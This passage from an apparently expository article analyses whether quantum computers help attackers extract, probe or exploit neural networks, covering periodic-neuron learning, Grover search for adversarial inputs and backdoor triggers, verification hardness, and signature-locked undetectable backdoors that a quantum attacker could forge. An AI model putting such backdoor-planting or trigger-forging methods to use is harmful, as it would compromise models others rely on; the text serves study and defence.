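Here x is a list of d inputs, w is a list of d secret weights, and x·w is the weighted sum of the inputs. The output goes through one full cycle each time the weighted sum grows by 1, so researchers call the unit a periodic neuron. The general version adds faster waves to give β₁cos(2π x·w) + β₂cos(4π x·w) + …, with up to D terms, where the βs are also secret.

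Gradient descent can't find w. Suppose the learner's current guess is v, and its error is the average of (cos(2π x·v) − cos(2π x·w))² over the data. If each input follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, this error is almost exactly

1 − exp(−2π²|v − w|²)

where |v − w| is the distance between the guess and the truth. (The formula fails if v is close to zero or to −w, and −w gives the same function anyway.) At a distance of 1, the error is below 1 by about 3 × 10⁻⁹. At a distance of 3, the difference is less than 10⁻⁷⁷. Gradient descent moves v in whichever direction reduces the error, but here every direction looks the same until v is almost right, and with many inputs there are exponentially many places to look.

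Lewis and colleagues adapted a 2018 proof by Ohad Shamir to derive a lower bound from this flatness. For normally distributed inputs, the number of approximate gradients a gradient-based method needs grows exponentially with the smaller of d and the squared length of w. They also proved a bound for correlational statistical queries, in which the learner picks any function of the inputs and receives the approximate average of that function multiplied by the network's output. Cosines with well-separated weights are almost uncorrelated with each other, so the learner can detect only a few of the exponentially many candidates with each query. If each average may be off by about 1/d⁴, the learner needs exponentially many queries.

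### Finding the period

The quantum learner makes quantum statistical queries, in which it chooses a measurement on the quantum example state and receives the average result to within some tolerance. This access is weaker than having copies of the state, because the learner can't measure several copies jointly.

Changing the input x₁ by 1/w₁ changes the weighted sum by exactly 1 and leaves the output unchanged. The network is therefore periodic in each input, and each period gives one weight. Here is the Fourier step for a network with one input and w = 4, on a grid of 12 points from 0 to 11/12.

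1. The outputs run 1, −½, −½ and then repeat. The example state holds all 12 grid points with these labels.
2. Reading the label gives 1 a third of the time, which leaves a superposition of grid points 0, 3, 6 and 9. Otherwise it leaves a superposition of the other eight.
3. A Fourier transform converts positions into frequencies. In both cases, the contributions cancel everywhere except at 0, 4 and 8.
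4. Reading the register gives 0 five times in nine, which reveals nothing. It gives 4 or 8 two times in nine each. The 8 stands for −4, because the count wraps round at 12, and a weight of −4 produces the same cosine. Either result gives w = 4.

With d inputs, the learner transforms one input's register at a time. The other inputs take random values, which shift the wave without changing its period.

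For most weights, the period isn't a whole number of grid steps, so Lewis and colleagues use an algorithm that Sean Hallgren designed for a problem in number theory. For instance, with 1,000 grid points and a period of 7.3 steps, two runs might give 274 and 411. Their ratio is 2/3, which suggests that they are roughly the second and third multiples of 1,000 divided by the period. That would make the period about 2 × 1,000/274, or 7.3. Other simple fractions may also fit, so the learner tests each candidate period by measuring how well the function matches a copy of itself shifted by that amount. Once it has all the weights, it finds the βs by ordinary gradient descent, which now works because the frequencies are right.

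The whole procedure takes about dD queries, multiplied by large logarithmic factors. The detailed theorem includes the fifth power of a logarithm, which, taken literally, is over ten million for 3,072 inputs, although an actual run might need far fewer queries.

### What the result requires

The advantage depends on several conditions:

- The learner needs quantum example states, on a grid that it can choose, and Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that the practical origin of these states is an open question.
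- The unit must be periodic, with a finite number of cosines, and every weight must be positive and not too small.
- The inputs must follow a sufficiently flat distribution. A normal distribution qualifies if it is wide enough that, for example, the density for each input varies by no more than a tenth over the range in use. These variations multiply, so with 100 inputs the density at a corner can still be nearly 40,000 times lower than at the centre.
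- The lower bounds apply only to classical learners that use gradients or correlational statistical queries. For functions with real-number outputs, general statistical queries can be more powerful. The quantum algorithm itself makes one type of query that isn't correlational.

A flat distribution is an advance on earlier work, which mostly assumed that all inputs were equally likely. It is also consistent with the theorem that quantum examples give no advantage in the amount of data needed when the distribution can be anything. The restriction on classical learners matters more for extraction, because it makes sense in a study of how networks train but an attacker has no reason to follow it.

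### A classical attacker who chooses the inputs

An attacker who can send ordinary inputs and see the outputs needs only one query per weight. Suppose the secret weights are 3 and 4, and the attacker knows only that both are positive and no larger than 5. The input (0.1, 0) gives cos(2π × 0.3) = −0.309. The inverse cosine of this output is 0.3 of a cycle, and dividing by 0.1 gives the first weight, 3. The input (0, 0.1) gives −0.809, or 0.4 of a cycle, so the second weight is 4. Each answer is unique because an input of 0.1 can't take the wave past half a cycle when the weights are no larger than 5.

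For 3,072 inputs, this takes 3,072 queries. If the weights could also be negative, another 3,071 queries would show which ones share a sign. Rounded answers slow the attacker down but don't stop them. After getting a rough value for a weight, the attacker can double the length of the step, which doubles the number of cycles and gives roughly one more binary digit of the weight. In the general version, the output along one axis is a sum of D waves, and standard signal processing can recover their frequencies from a number of accurate samples proportional to D.

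The exponential advantage therefore disappears if the attacker can query the network. The quantum learner needs its Fourier transform because all the inputs vary at once in the examples it receives. A classical attacker who can query the network can vary one input while holding the others fixed, so they don't need the transform.

Several other types of function show a similar pattern, including decision trees. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (Chatterjee, 2026) surveys quantum algorithms that learn decision trees in polynomial time from quantum examples when all inputs are equally likely. Classical learners can also do this in polynomial time if they can choose the inputs, as with the DNF formulas in the first section.

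### Random examples and lattice reduction

An attacker with only random labelled examples is in a much worse position, but can still succeed if the labels are precise enough. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) gives a classical algorithm that recovers w from d + 1 random examples, only one more than the attacker would need if the network returned the weighted sum itself.

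The inverse cosine of a label gives the weighted sum, except for its sign and an unknown whole number of cycles. Song and colleagues find these whole numbers with the LLL algorithm, a 1982 method for finding short vectors in a lattice. Solving ordinary linear equations then gives the weights. Gradient methods and statistical queries can't do this because they use only averages, while LLL uses the exact digits of individual labels.

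The permitted error is about e^(−d³), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of inputs. A network with ten inputs would therefore have to give more than 400 correct decimal places. The running time is polynomial but grows roughly as d⁶, which is about 8 × 10²⁰ for 3,072 inputs.

Song and colleagues proved a hardness result for larger errors. If the labels may be off by an amount that shrinks only polynomially with d, and the wave oscillates fast enough, then any efficient method that predicts the output noticeably better than a constant would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding nearly shortest vectors in general lattices. These lattices lack the structure that November's algorithm exploits. The examples still contain enough information to find w if the errors are below a small constant, because an exponential-time search can then find it from a modest number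 of them.

This hardness result also applies to learners that have quantum computers but only ordinary examples, so a quantum computer alone would probably not help anyone learn a periodic neuron. The advantage that Lewis and colleagues found comes from the quantum example states.

Lewis and colleagues round the labels far too coarsely for LLL to work, so LLL doesn't refute their comparison. The hardness proof doesn't quite support it, though, because the proof assumes different frequencies and errors from theirs. They expect the problem to stay hard for all efficient classical learners in their setting, but leave the proof to future work.

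### Functions that hide a factoring problem

In a separate group of results, the learner needs no quantum access. It receives ordinary examples and uses the quantum computer only to calculate, as a real attacker would have to.

Consider a network that takes a number x, finds the number y whose cube leaves remainder x when divided by 33, and outputs the last bit of y. Since 5³ = 125 leaves remainder 26, the input 26 gives the last bit of 5, which is 1. The network's designer knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and can use this to find a secret exponent, which is 7 because 3 × 7 leaves remainder 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Raising 26 to the power 7 and taking the remainder after dividing by 33 gives back y = 5.

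If 33 is replaced with a number hundreds of digits long, a classical learner can still make as many labelled examples as it likes by cubing numbers of its own choice, but nobody has published an efficient way to label a new x without the factors. A quantum computer factors the number with Shor's algorithm and calculates the exponent. The learner then has a perfect copy of the function that runs on an ordinary computer.

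Servedio and Gortler made this argument for functions that Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant had built on factoring. They also applied it to a construction by Dana Angluin and Michael Kharitonov that resists classical learners who choose their inputs. That construction uses encryption that stays secure even if the attacker can have other messages decrypted on request. So if factoring is hard for classical computers, a quantum computer can learn some functions by querying them that no efficient classical attacker can. Neural networks can carry out any fixed calculation on bits, so some networks compute these functions.

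Servedio and Gortler later showed that any classical one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute but hard for a classical computer to reverse, can be used to construct a learning problem that a quantum computer can solve efficiently and a classical computer cannot. *A Survey of Quantum Learning Theory* (2017) notes that this holds even if a quantum computer can't reverse the function either. The construction relies on superposition queries, so we can infer little from it about attacks on an ordinary service.

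### Functions that hide a logarithm

Liu, Arunachalam and Temme used discrete logarithms instead, in *A rigorous and robust quantum speed-up in supervised machine learning* (2020). As a small example, the powers of 2 leave the remainders 1, 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 when divided by 11. The discrete logarithm of a number is its position in this list, counting from 0, so the logarithm of 5 is 4. Suppose the secret rule labels a number "+" if its logarithm is between 2 and 6, and "−" otherwise.

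| Order of the inputs | Inputs | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| By size | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | − − − + + − − + + + |
| By logarithm | 1, 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 | − − + + + + + − − − |

The plus signs form a single block when the inputs are sorted by their discrete logarithms. Even when the prime is hundreds of digits long, a quantum computer can use Shor's algorithm to convert any input to its logarithm, and then it only has to find where the block starts. Liu, Arunachalam and Temme's learner labels 99 per cent of inputs correctly. If discrete logarithms are hard for classical computers, no efficient classical learner can do noticeably better than guessing.

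After the conversion, the remaining learning is very easy. In a simplified version in *Power of data in quantum machine learning* (2020), the label is the sign of a quadratic function of the logarithm, with three unknown coefficients. *Non-variational supervised quantum kernel methods* (2026) describes this version as more accessible to experiments, but the advantage still depends on the hidden logarithm.

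Gyurik and Dunjko describe a general method for constructing such problems in *On establishing learning separations between classical and quantum machine learning* (2022). It uses a function g that is easy to compute but hard to reverse classically, and gives each input g(y) a label that depends on y in some simple way. Anyone can make examples by starting from y. A quantum computer that can reverse g recovers y from each input, while a classical learner has to work with g(y). Chatterjee shows that the factoring and logarithm separations both come from the hidden subgroup problem, a generalisation of finding a period.

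In some of these cases, the classical learner fails even though it has enough information about the function. *Exponential separations between classical and quantum learners* (2023) includes a separation for a class that contains only one function. The learner therefore knows the function in advance, but a classical computer still can't calculate the labels efficiently.

An ordinary neural network runs on classical hardware. If discrete logarithms are classically hard, nobody can build an ordinary network of manageable size that computes the logarithm functions' labels for a large prime, so these functions cannot be targets for extraction. The cube-root function can be a target because it has a trapdoor, which lets anyone who knows the factors of the modulus compute it easily. Only functions with this kind of trapdoor can be built into an ordinary network and still be too hard for a classical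 attacker to learn.

### Newer separations

The factoring and logarithm results assume that no fast classical algorithm exists for those problems. *Unconditional Quantum PAC Learning Advantage in the Large Error Regime* needs no such assumption, but its quantum learner is barely better than guessing. From a single quantum example of any function with n-bit inputs, it produces a short formula that agrees with the function slightly more than half the time. For 100-bit inputs, the guaranteed margin above half is about one part in 10¹⁸, and the learner achieves it with probability 53 per cent.

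A classical learner that picks a formula at random, without looking at any data, can reach a margin of the same order with a fixed probability below one half. To succeed with probability above one half, a classical learner needs on the order of 2^(n/2) queries. A similar result at useful accuracy is unlikely soon, because it would prove that randomised classical algorithms can't efficiently solve every problem in NP, a question closely related to P versus NP.

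*A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* (2026) studies learners that generate new data resembling their examples. It finds a case in which a learner with a quantum computer succeeds when given quantum examples but fails when given classical ones.

### Whether trained networks resemble these functions

Lewis and colleagues cite work that uses networks with periodic units to represent images and three-dimensional scenes, and to model how dissolved substances spread. But these networks usually have many periodic units and only a few inputs, such as the coordinates of a point in a picture. The hard case has many inputs that feed a single, rapidly oscillating unit.

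A ReLU network can approximate that unit by building the wave from short straight pieces, and Song and colleagues show that one hidden layer is enough. For 3,072 inputs and the lowest frequency that their hardness result allows, the wave goes through about 900 cycles over the range where nearly all the data lie. At ten straight pieces per cycle, the network needs about 9,000 units. These units all have the same input weights, up to scale, and differ only in their constants.

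Training is very unlikely to produce this arrangement, or a network that hides a cipher or a factoring problem. Even if the labels came from a periodic neuron, the theorem about gradients implies that gradient descent would almost certainly fail to find the weights.

The best evidence for periodicity in commercial models is indirect. Lewis and colleagues mention signs of periodic structure in the features of large language models, the internal patterns that represent concepts. An outsider couldn't apply the Fourier step to these features directly, because a period in an internal feature isn't a period in the text that a customer sends. Lewis and colleagues instead suggest that someone who already has a trained network could prepare quantum example states from it and look for a simpler description of what it computes.

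## What a quantum computer adds for an attacker who holds the weights

An attacker who holds the weights can run the network in superposition on their own quantum computer. In principle, they can then use Grover's algorithm to search for adversarial inputs, or for triggers, which are inputs that switch on behaviour someone has hidden in the network. Grover's algorithm applies because running the network on a candidate shows whether it works.

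### Searching the inputs near a picture

Take a black-and-white picture that a network labels correctly, and suppose the attacker may repaint eight of its pixels. Each of the eight can be black or white, so there are 256 versions. Suppose exactly one of them gets the wrong label. Trying the versions one by one takes about 128 runs of the network on average. Grover's algorithm works like this:

1. The attacker puts eight qubits, one for each pixel, into an equal superposition. Each version has amplitude 1/16, or about 0.063.
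2. They run the network on the superposition, flip the sign of any version with the wrong label, and run the network backwards to clear its intermediate results.
3. They reflect every amplitude about the average, which raises the adversarial version's amplitude to about 0.187.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 eleven more times and read the qubits.

After one round, the chance of reading the adversarial version is 3.5 per cent. After twelve rounds, which take 24 runs of the network, half of them backwards, it is over 99.9 per cent. The attacker has to stop there because more rounds lower the chance, to below 1 per cent by the 25th.

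The search takes fewer rounds when there are more solutions. If M of the N candidates work, the number of rounds is proportional to √(N/M). If four of the 256 versions are adversarial, six rounds are enough. *Quantum advantage in training binary neural networks* (2018) uses the same formula for the related search for good weights.

A standard picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. If the attacker may change up to three of them, there are about 80 million versions, and if only one fools the network, Grover's algorithm needs about 7,000 rounds to find it. With up to ten changes, there are 2.3 × 10²² versions and the search takes about 120 billion rounds. In practice, many versions may fool the network, and the search time then depends only on the share that do. If one nearby picture in a million does, random testing takes about a million runs and Grover's algorithm about 800 rounds.

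### Why the square root is the limit

*Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) proves the square-root limit, which applies to any algorithm that only runs the network and looks at the answers. The proof compares a network that labels all N nearby pictures correctly with one that is identical except that it gets one picture, y, wrong. A search algorithm has to tell these networks apart without knowing y in advance.

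Suppose the algorithm makes T queries to the first network. In each query, the squared amplitudes of the N pictures add up to at most 1, so over all the queries they add up to at most T. The average total per picture is therefore at most T/N, and at least one picture, which we call y, has a total no larger than the average.

Now replace the first network with the second. Each query differs only in what it does to y, and flipping the sign of an amplitude a moves the quantum state by a distance of 2a. The steps between queries are the same for both networks and preserve distances, so the gap between the two states can grow only during queries. After T queries it is at most twice the sum of y's amplitudes. Their squares add up to at most T/N, and T numbers whose squares add up to S cannot add up to more than √(TS). The gap is therefore at most

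2 × √(T × T/N) = 2T/√N

To tell the networks apart reliably, the algorithm needs a gap of some fixed size, whatever N is, so T must grow at least in proportion to √N. Grover's algorithm widens the gap at almost exactly this maximum rate. Early in the search, doubling the number of queries roughly quadruples the chance of success, compared with only doubling it in a classical search.

The theorem rules out the exponential speedup that Kirkwood expects from running every test in parallel.

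The quantum advantage is now also more firmly limited for other yes-or-no questions about black boxes. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence, using an internal Claude model, has fully proved the conjecture that a classical algorithm can imitate a quantum one on most black boxes with only polynomially more queries. Blanc and colleagues had proved it for a fixed number of rounds. If the quantum algorithm makes T queries, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits of the black box. By the theorem, at least one bit noticeably influences this polynomial unless the polynomial is nearly constant. The classical algorithm looks up that bit and repeats until the answer is nearly settled.

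Bennett and colleagues emphasise that their theorem rules out fast quantum algorithms for NP-complete problems only if those algorithms treat the problem as a black box. An attacker with the weights can look inside the network, but they can do that with a classical computer too.

### Following the slopes

The two-unit network from the earlier sections shows how much the weights help an attacker. Suppose again that it answers yes when y is more than 6. At the input (2, 2), both units are on, so y = 4x₁ − 5x₂ + 9, which equals 7. The attacker can lower y by reducing x₁ and raising x₂. Moving each by 0.12 gives (1.88, 2.12), where y is 5.92 and the answer is no. The attacker has found this adversarial input by calculating the slopes once, without searching.

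The method works even better on real pictures because, with 3,072 inputs, thousands of changes too small to notice can all push the output in the same direction. Backpropagation computes the slopes, but they change at each crease, so attackers usually take a few dozen small steps instead of one large one. This takes about as much computation as perhaps a hundred runs of the network. *Quantum Robustness Verification* (Franco, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) notes that defences without a mathematical guarantee have been easy to break.

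Grover's algorithm would need fewer than a hundred runs of the network only if more than about one in 4,000 nearby pictures fooled it. In that case, an ordinary computer testing pictures at random would also easily find one, in a few thousand runs.

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, so attackers use the slopes to choose promising token swaps and then test them. A blind search would be hopeless even on a quantum computer. There are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so if only one of them worked, Grover's algorithm would need about 10⁴⁷ rounds to find it.

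### Proving that no adversarial input exists

If an attack based on slopes fails, an adversarial input may still exist. Finding out for certain is called exact or complete verification, and Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A simple construction shows why it is hard. The classic NP-complete problem 3-SAT gives a list of clauses, such as "a or not b or c", and asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

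1 − max(0, b − a − c)

is 0 if a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, which is the one case that breaks the clause. It is 1 in the other seven cases. A network can add up one such expression for each of m clauses. It also has to penalise inputs between 0 and 1, which could otherwise satisfy clauses by cheating. For each input x, it therefore subtracts max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − ½), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The output then reaches m only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds.

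Suppose an attacker starts from the input in which every value is ½ and wants to know whether changes of at most ½ can raise the output to m. Anyone who can answer that for every such network can solve 3-SAT. For a formula with n variables, the network needs only m + 2n units.

Exact verifiers work through the units one at a time. In the two-unit network, if each input may move by up to 0.1 from (2, 2), both units stay on. The formula y = 4x₁ − 5x₂ + 9 therefore holds across that range, and y is always at least 6.1, which proves that the range contains no adversarial input. If a unit could be either on or off within the permitted range, it is called unstable, and the verifier has to consider both cases. Fixing every unstable unit as on or off leaves a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But 40 unstable units give 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion linear programs.

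Branch and bound avoids checking most of the combinations. The verifier first replaces each unstable unit's bent graph with a triangle that encloses it, which gives a quick but pessimistic estimate of how close the network can come to a wrong answer. If even this estimate rules out a wrong answer, the verifier is finished with all the combinations it covers. If not, it splits the problem in two, with one unstable unit on in one half and off in the other, and makes a new estimate for each half.

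Grover's algorithm could search the trillion combinations in about 820,000 rounds, but that is almost no gain if branch and bound needs only a million estimates. A better quantum approach is to speed up the branching search itself. Meichanetzidis, Laakkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage*, describe an algorithm by Ashley Montanaro that gives any classical backtracking search a quadratic speedup. Montanaro later adapted it to branch and bound. A search with a million branching points would then take on the order of a thousand steps, multiplied by a factor that grows with the depth of the search. However, each step would have to calculate an estimate in superposition, and Meichanetzidis and colleagues say quadratic speedups are generally regarded as impractical for this kind of problem.

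Franco and colleagues proposed a hybrid method for certifying that a network is safe. A classical computer solves the linear program for one combination of on and off units, and the solution supplies a new constraint on which combinations are worth trying. A quantum device then looks for the best combination under all the constraints so far, and the two take turns until their values meet. With too few qubits, the method can fail to certify a safe network, but any certificate it issues is valid. Franco and colleagues called the method a proof of concept and wrote that the quantum hardware of the time could not compete with classical solvers, but they hoped for polynomial speedups from better machines.

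Even a good quantum verifier would probably help defenders more than attackers, because defenders want to know that no adversarial inputs exist, while an attacker needs only one.

### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Until October 2026, most theorists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that there is some c above zero for which every classical algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on n variables. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it that month. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, leaving out a polynomial factor, as

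2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so for any c above zero, the algorithm takes less than 2^(cn) time once n is large enough. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says an internal Claude model found its core algorithm with no human input. Both algorithms also count the solutions.

Grover's algorithm takes about 2^(n/2) rounds to search all the assignments for a 3-SAT problem with n variables, so the new classical algorithms are asymptotically faster. They are also asymptotically faster than the combination of Montanaro's method and the best classical backtracking, which was the fastest known approach to 3-SAT by that measure until October.

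This has no practical effect. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. Meichanetzidis and colleagues cite an estimate that the new algorithms overtake brute force on typical hard problems at 2^(550 billion) variables. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version will ever beat CDCL, the method behind practical SAT solvers.

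The new algorithms don't give a faster search for adversarial inputs, even in theory, unless the network is extremely small for its number of inputs, because turning a network into a 3-SAT problem requires adding a variable for every logic gate in the calculation. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) explains this standard technique, called the Tseitin encoding. For a gate that outputs z = x or y, it adds the clauses "not x or z", "not y or z" and "x or y or not z", which together force z to have the right value.

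Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted a network with 784 inputs and 100,480 weights. If the inputs are black-and-white pictures, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ of them to try. The 3-SAT version would have at least a few million variables, because the network does about 100,000 multiplications and each takes many gates. Constants aside, the encoding increases the exponent by a factor of several thousand, and the new algorithm then reduces it by a factor of about five. Even a much smaller increase is too much. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that for some problems on graphs with n points, a natural encoding needs about n log n variables, which is enough to lose the subexponential running time.

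*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extended the result to problems whose constraints are circuits, each involving up to n^(9/10) of the n variables. A verifier could then treat a whole unit as one constraint instead of adding a variable for every gate. But it would still need variables for each unit's value, and a network with many more units than inputs would require too many variables.

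Exact verification still looks hard. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to an older and weaker assumption that the new algorithms don't contradict, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It implies that no classical algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero. If it holds, the construction above implies that no classical algorithm can verify every ReLU network with u units in time 2^(u^0.99).

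The refutation doesn't make quantum computers much easier to simulate either. Meichanetzidis and colleagues calculated that the new algorithms beat the obvious way to simulate n qubits only when the quantum circuit has fewer than about n√(log n) gates, whereas Shor's algorithm needs on the order of n² log n gates.

### Backdoors locked with a password or a signature

Gradients are little help in finding a trigger that works like a password. If someone builds a network to misbehave whenever part of the input equals a certain string, an attacker who holds the weights might find the string in them. A more careful builder stores only a one-way hash of the password, so a nearly correct guess gives no sign of being close. Grover's algorithm could find a 64-bit password in about 3.4 billion rounds, but a 256-bit password would take about 2¹²⁸ rounds.

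An attacker who doesn't know how the trigger works also needs a way to recognise the hidden behaviour, such as comparing the network's answers with those of a trusted copy. Grover's algorithm can find only inputs that its check flags, so it would miss any misbehaviour that nobody had thought to check for.

Anyone who sees a password used once can use it again. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir avoided this weakness in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) by using digital signatures, which are made with a secret key and checked with a public key. The backdoored network treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. In a picture, the signature could sit in the last digits of some pixel values, where nobody would see it. If the signature is valid, the network gives whatever answer the planter wants, and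 otherwise it behaves normally.

Their paper proves that no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor just by querying the network, because finding any difference in its outputs would require forging a signature. It also proves that someone who has seen inputs that activate the backdoor still can't make new ones. Both proofs assume that forging signatures is hard. They don't cover someone who inspects the weights, where the signature check may be visible.

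The cube-root function from the previous section can serve as a small version of an RSA signature. The network contains the public number 33. It takes a message x and a signature y, and checks whether y³ leaves remainder x when divided by 33. For example, 5 is the valid signature for 26, because 5³ = 125 leaves remainder 26. Anyone can check a signature, but signing a new message quickly requires the secret exponent, which is computed from the factors of the public number.

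An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could take the public key from the weights, factor it with Shor's algorithm and sign any message, which would let them activate a backdoor that someone else had planted. If the backdoor used an elliptic-curve signature, they would use Shor's algorithm for discrete logarithms instead. They would need the quantum computer only once, because the forged inputs are ordinary data that would work on every copy of the network, including copies behind an online service. A classical attacker who found the signature check could learn that the backdoor existed and could perhaps remove it from their own copy, but could not use it.

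This is an exponential quantum advantage against an ordinary neural network, and the attacker doesn't need to query anyone else's machine in superposition. But the advantage exists only because someone built RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography into the network.

The planter can also avoid the problem by choosing a different signature scheme. The 2022 paper notes that any one-way function is enough to build a signature scheme. Shor's algorithm has no known use against signatures based on hash functions, which scramble data into a short fingerprint. Grover's algorithm would reduce the search for an input with a given 256-bit fingerprint to about 2¹²⁸ rounds, which is still infeasible. Bennett and colleagues proved that a quantum computer needs at least about 2^(n/3) steps to invert a random permutation of n-bit strings, treated as a black box, which gives some theoretical support for relying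 on such functions. Lattice signatures would also resist Shor's algorithm, although the security of those built on structured lattices now depends on November's quasi-polynomial attack staying impractical.

Changing the scheme protects only new backdoors, because the planter can't alter copies of a network that other people have already saved. An attacker could keep a copy with an RSA check in it until a suitable quantum computer exists.

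*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) addresses the case where someone inspects the weights. Its method obfuscates the network with the signing key inside. A quantum attacker who could undo the obfuscation could read the signing key instead of forging a signature, even if the signature scheme were quantum-resistant. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published the first general obfuscation scheme based on well-studied assumptions. It relied partly on elliptic curves, and Shor's algorithm breaks that part.

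### Explaining how a network works

Someone who holds the weights may also want to understand the network, to find weaknesses or to check that it is safe. A classical computer can already compute the value of every unit for any input, so the hard part is working out what the values mean.

Quantum computers could speed up some of the measurements. Random sampling takes about 1/ε² runs to estimate, to within an error of ε, how often a unit is on over a large set of inputs. Amplitude estimation, a relative of Grover's algorithm, takes about 1/ε. For an error of one in 10,000, it needs roughly 10,000 runs instead of 100 million, before counting the extra computation in each quantum run. Grover's algorithm could also search for a small group of units that reproduces some behaviour of the whole network, again with at most a square-root speedup over brute force.

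In both cases, the researcher must first choose which unit or behaviour to study and write an exact test for it. A faster computer doesn't help with either step, as Sevilla and Moreno argued about alignment research in general.

Lewis and colleagues propose looking for simpler descriptions of trained networks. Their algorithm could in principle give more than a quadratic speedup, but only if the networks contain the kind of periodic structure it can find.

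## What an attack would cost on a real machine

Grover's algorithm and the other attacks in the previous section reduce the number of times an attacker has to run the network. But each run takes far more resources on a quantum computer than on an ordinary chip, and for ordinary networks this increase outweighs the reduction in runs.

### Why each run is expensive

An ordinary chip discards information as it computes. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three pairs of inputs, so the inputs can't be recovered from a 0. A quantum computer can't discard information without disturbing the superposition. It uses the Toffoli gate instead, which keeps both input bits and flips a third bit if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two.

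Because nothing is erased during a run, carries, partial sums and the value of every hidden unit remain at the end. These would spoil the interference, so the computer must clear them by running the circuit backwards, as in the Grover search above, which doubles the number of gates. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) notes that erasing intermediate values would likewise double the work in Shor's algorithm, and avoids this with a technique suited to period finding.

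Error correction adds a much larger overhead. Estimates usually assume that a physical qubit fails about once in 1,000 operations. The most common remedy, the surface code, spreads each logical qubit over a square grid of physical ones and checks them for errors about once a microsecond. A larger grid makes errors exponentially rarer. *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) includes a simple example in which each logical qubit takes 729 physical qubits, arranged in a 27-by-27 grid.

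The surface code also has no direct way to perform a Toffoli gate. The machine has to prepare a special state in a separate area, called a factory, and then consume that state to carry out the gate. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimates that one factory would allow a Toffoli gate every 170 microseconds. Gidney's newer design has six smaller factories, which together allow a Toffoli gate every 25 microseconds. An ordinary processor core completes a 64-bit operation in about a third of a nanosecond, and the same operation might take thousands of Toffoli gates on a quantum computer.

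### The cost of one run

Suppose, in round numbers, that multiplying two 8-bit numbers and adding the result to a running total takes 100 Toffoli gates, that erasure doubles that number, and that the machine performs one gate every 10 microseconds. The image network from the earlier sections has about 1.2 million weights and uses each one once per input, so one run takes 2.4 × 10⁸ gates, or 40 minutes. A large language model that uses 10¹¹ weights for each token would need 2 × 10¹³ gates, or about six years, per token.

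Published gate counts lead to similar results. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) uses 2N² Toffoli gates to multiply two N-bit numbers, which is 128 for 8-bit numbers. By Gidney's count, adding two n-bit numbers takes n − 1 gates, so adding the product to a 24-bit running total takes another 23, for a total of 151.

An attacker who holds the weights needs fewer gates, because one of the two numbers in each multiplication is known in advance. To multiply by 5, which is 101 in binary, the circuit skips the zero and only has to add the input to a copy of itself shifted by two places. A typical 8-bit weight has four ones, so the multiplication takes about four additions of eight gates each. Adding the result to the running total brings the count to about 55 gates. The ReLU step adds a negligible 24 or so gates per unit.

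| Gates per multiply-add | Time per gate | One run of the image network | One token of the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (round number) | 10 µs | 40 minutes | 6 years |
| 151 (weights held in qubits) | 25 µs | 2.5 hours | 24 years |
| 55 (weights known in advance) | 25 µs | 55 minutes | 9 years |
| 55 (weights known in advance) | 170 µs | 6 hours | 59 years |

The times include erasure and assume the gates run one after another. The round numbers are slightly optimistic but close enough to use below. On trapped ions, where Babbush and colleagues estimated about 17 milliseconds per Toffoli gate, the image network would take 47 days.

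A run also needs many qubits, because the circuit has to store intermediate values until it erases them. The network's 2,048 hidden units would take about 49,000 logical qubits at 24 bits each. If the whole picture is in superposition, its 3,072 values add another 24,576. Gidney's densest storage uses 430 physical qubits per logical qubit, so together these would take about 32 million physical qubits. The attacker could use fewer by erasing early layers sooner and recalculating them later, but that would require more gates.

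### Running gates in parallel

Most multiplications within a layer don't depend on each other, so a bigger machine could do many at once. If it performed 1,000 gates at a time, the image network would take 2.4 seconds and the language model 2.3 days per token. But each of Gidney's factories occupies about 16,000 physical qubits and supplies one gate every 150 microseconds. Performing 1,000 gates every 10 microseconds would require 15,000 factories, or about 240 million physical qubits. To produce one token per second, the machine would need three billion factories and nearly 50 trillion qubits.

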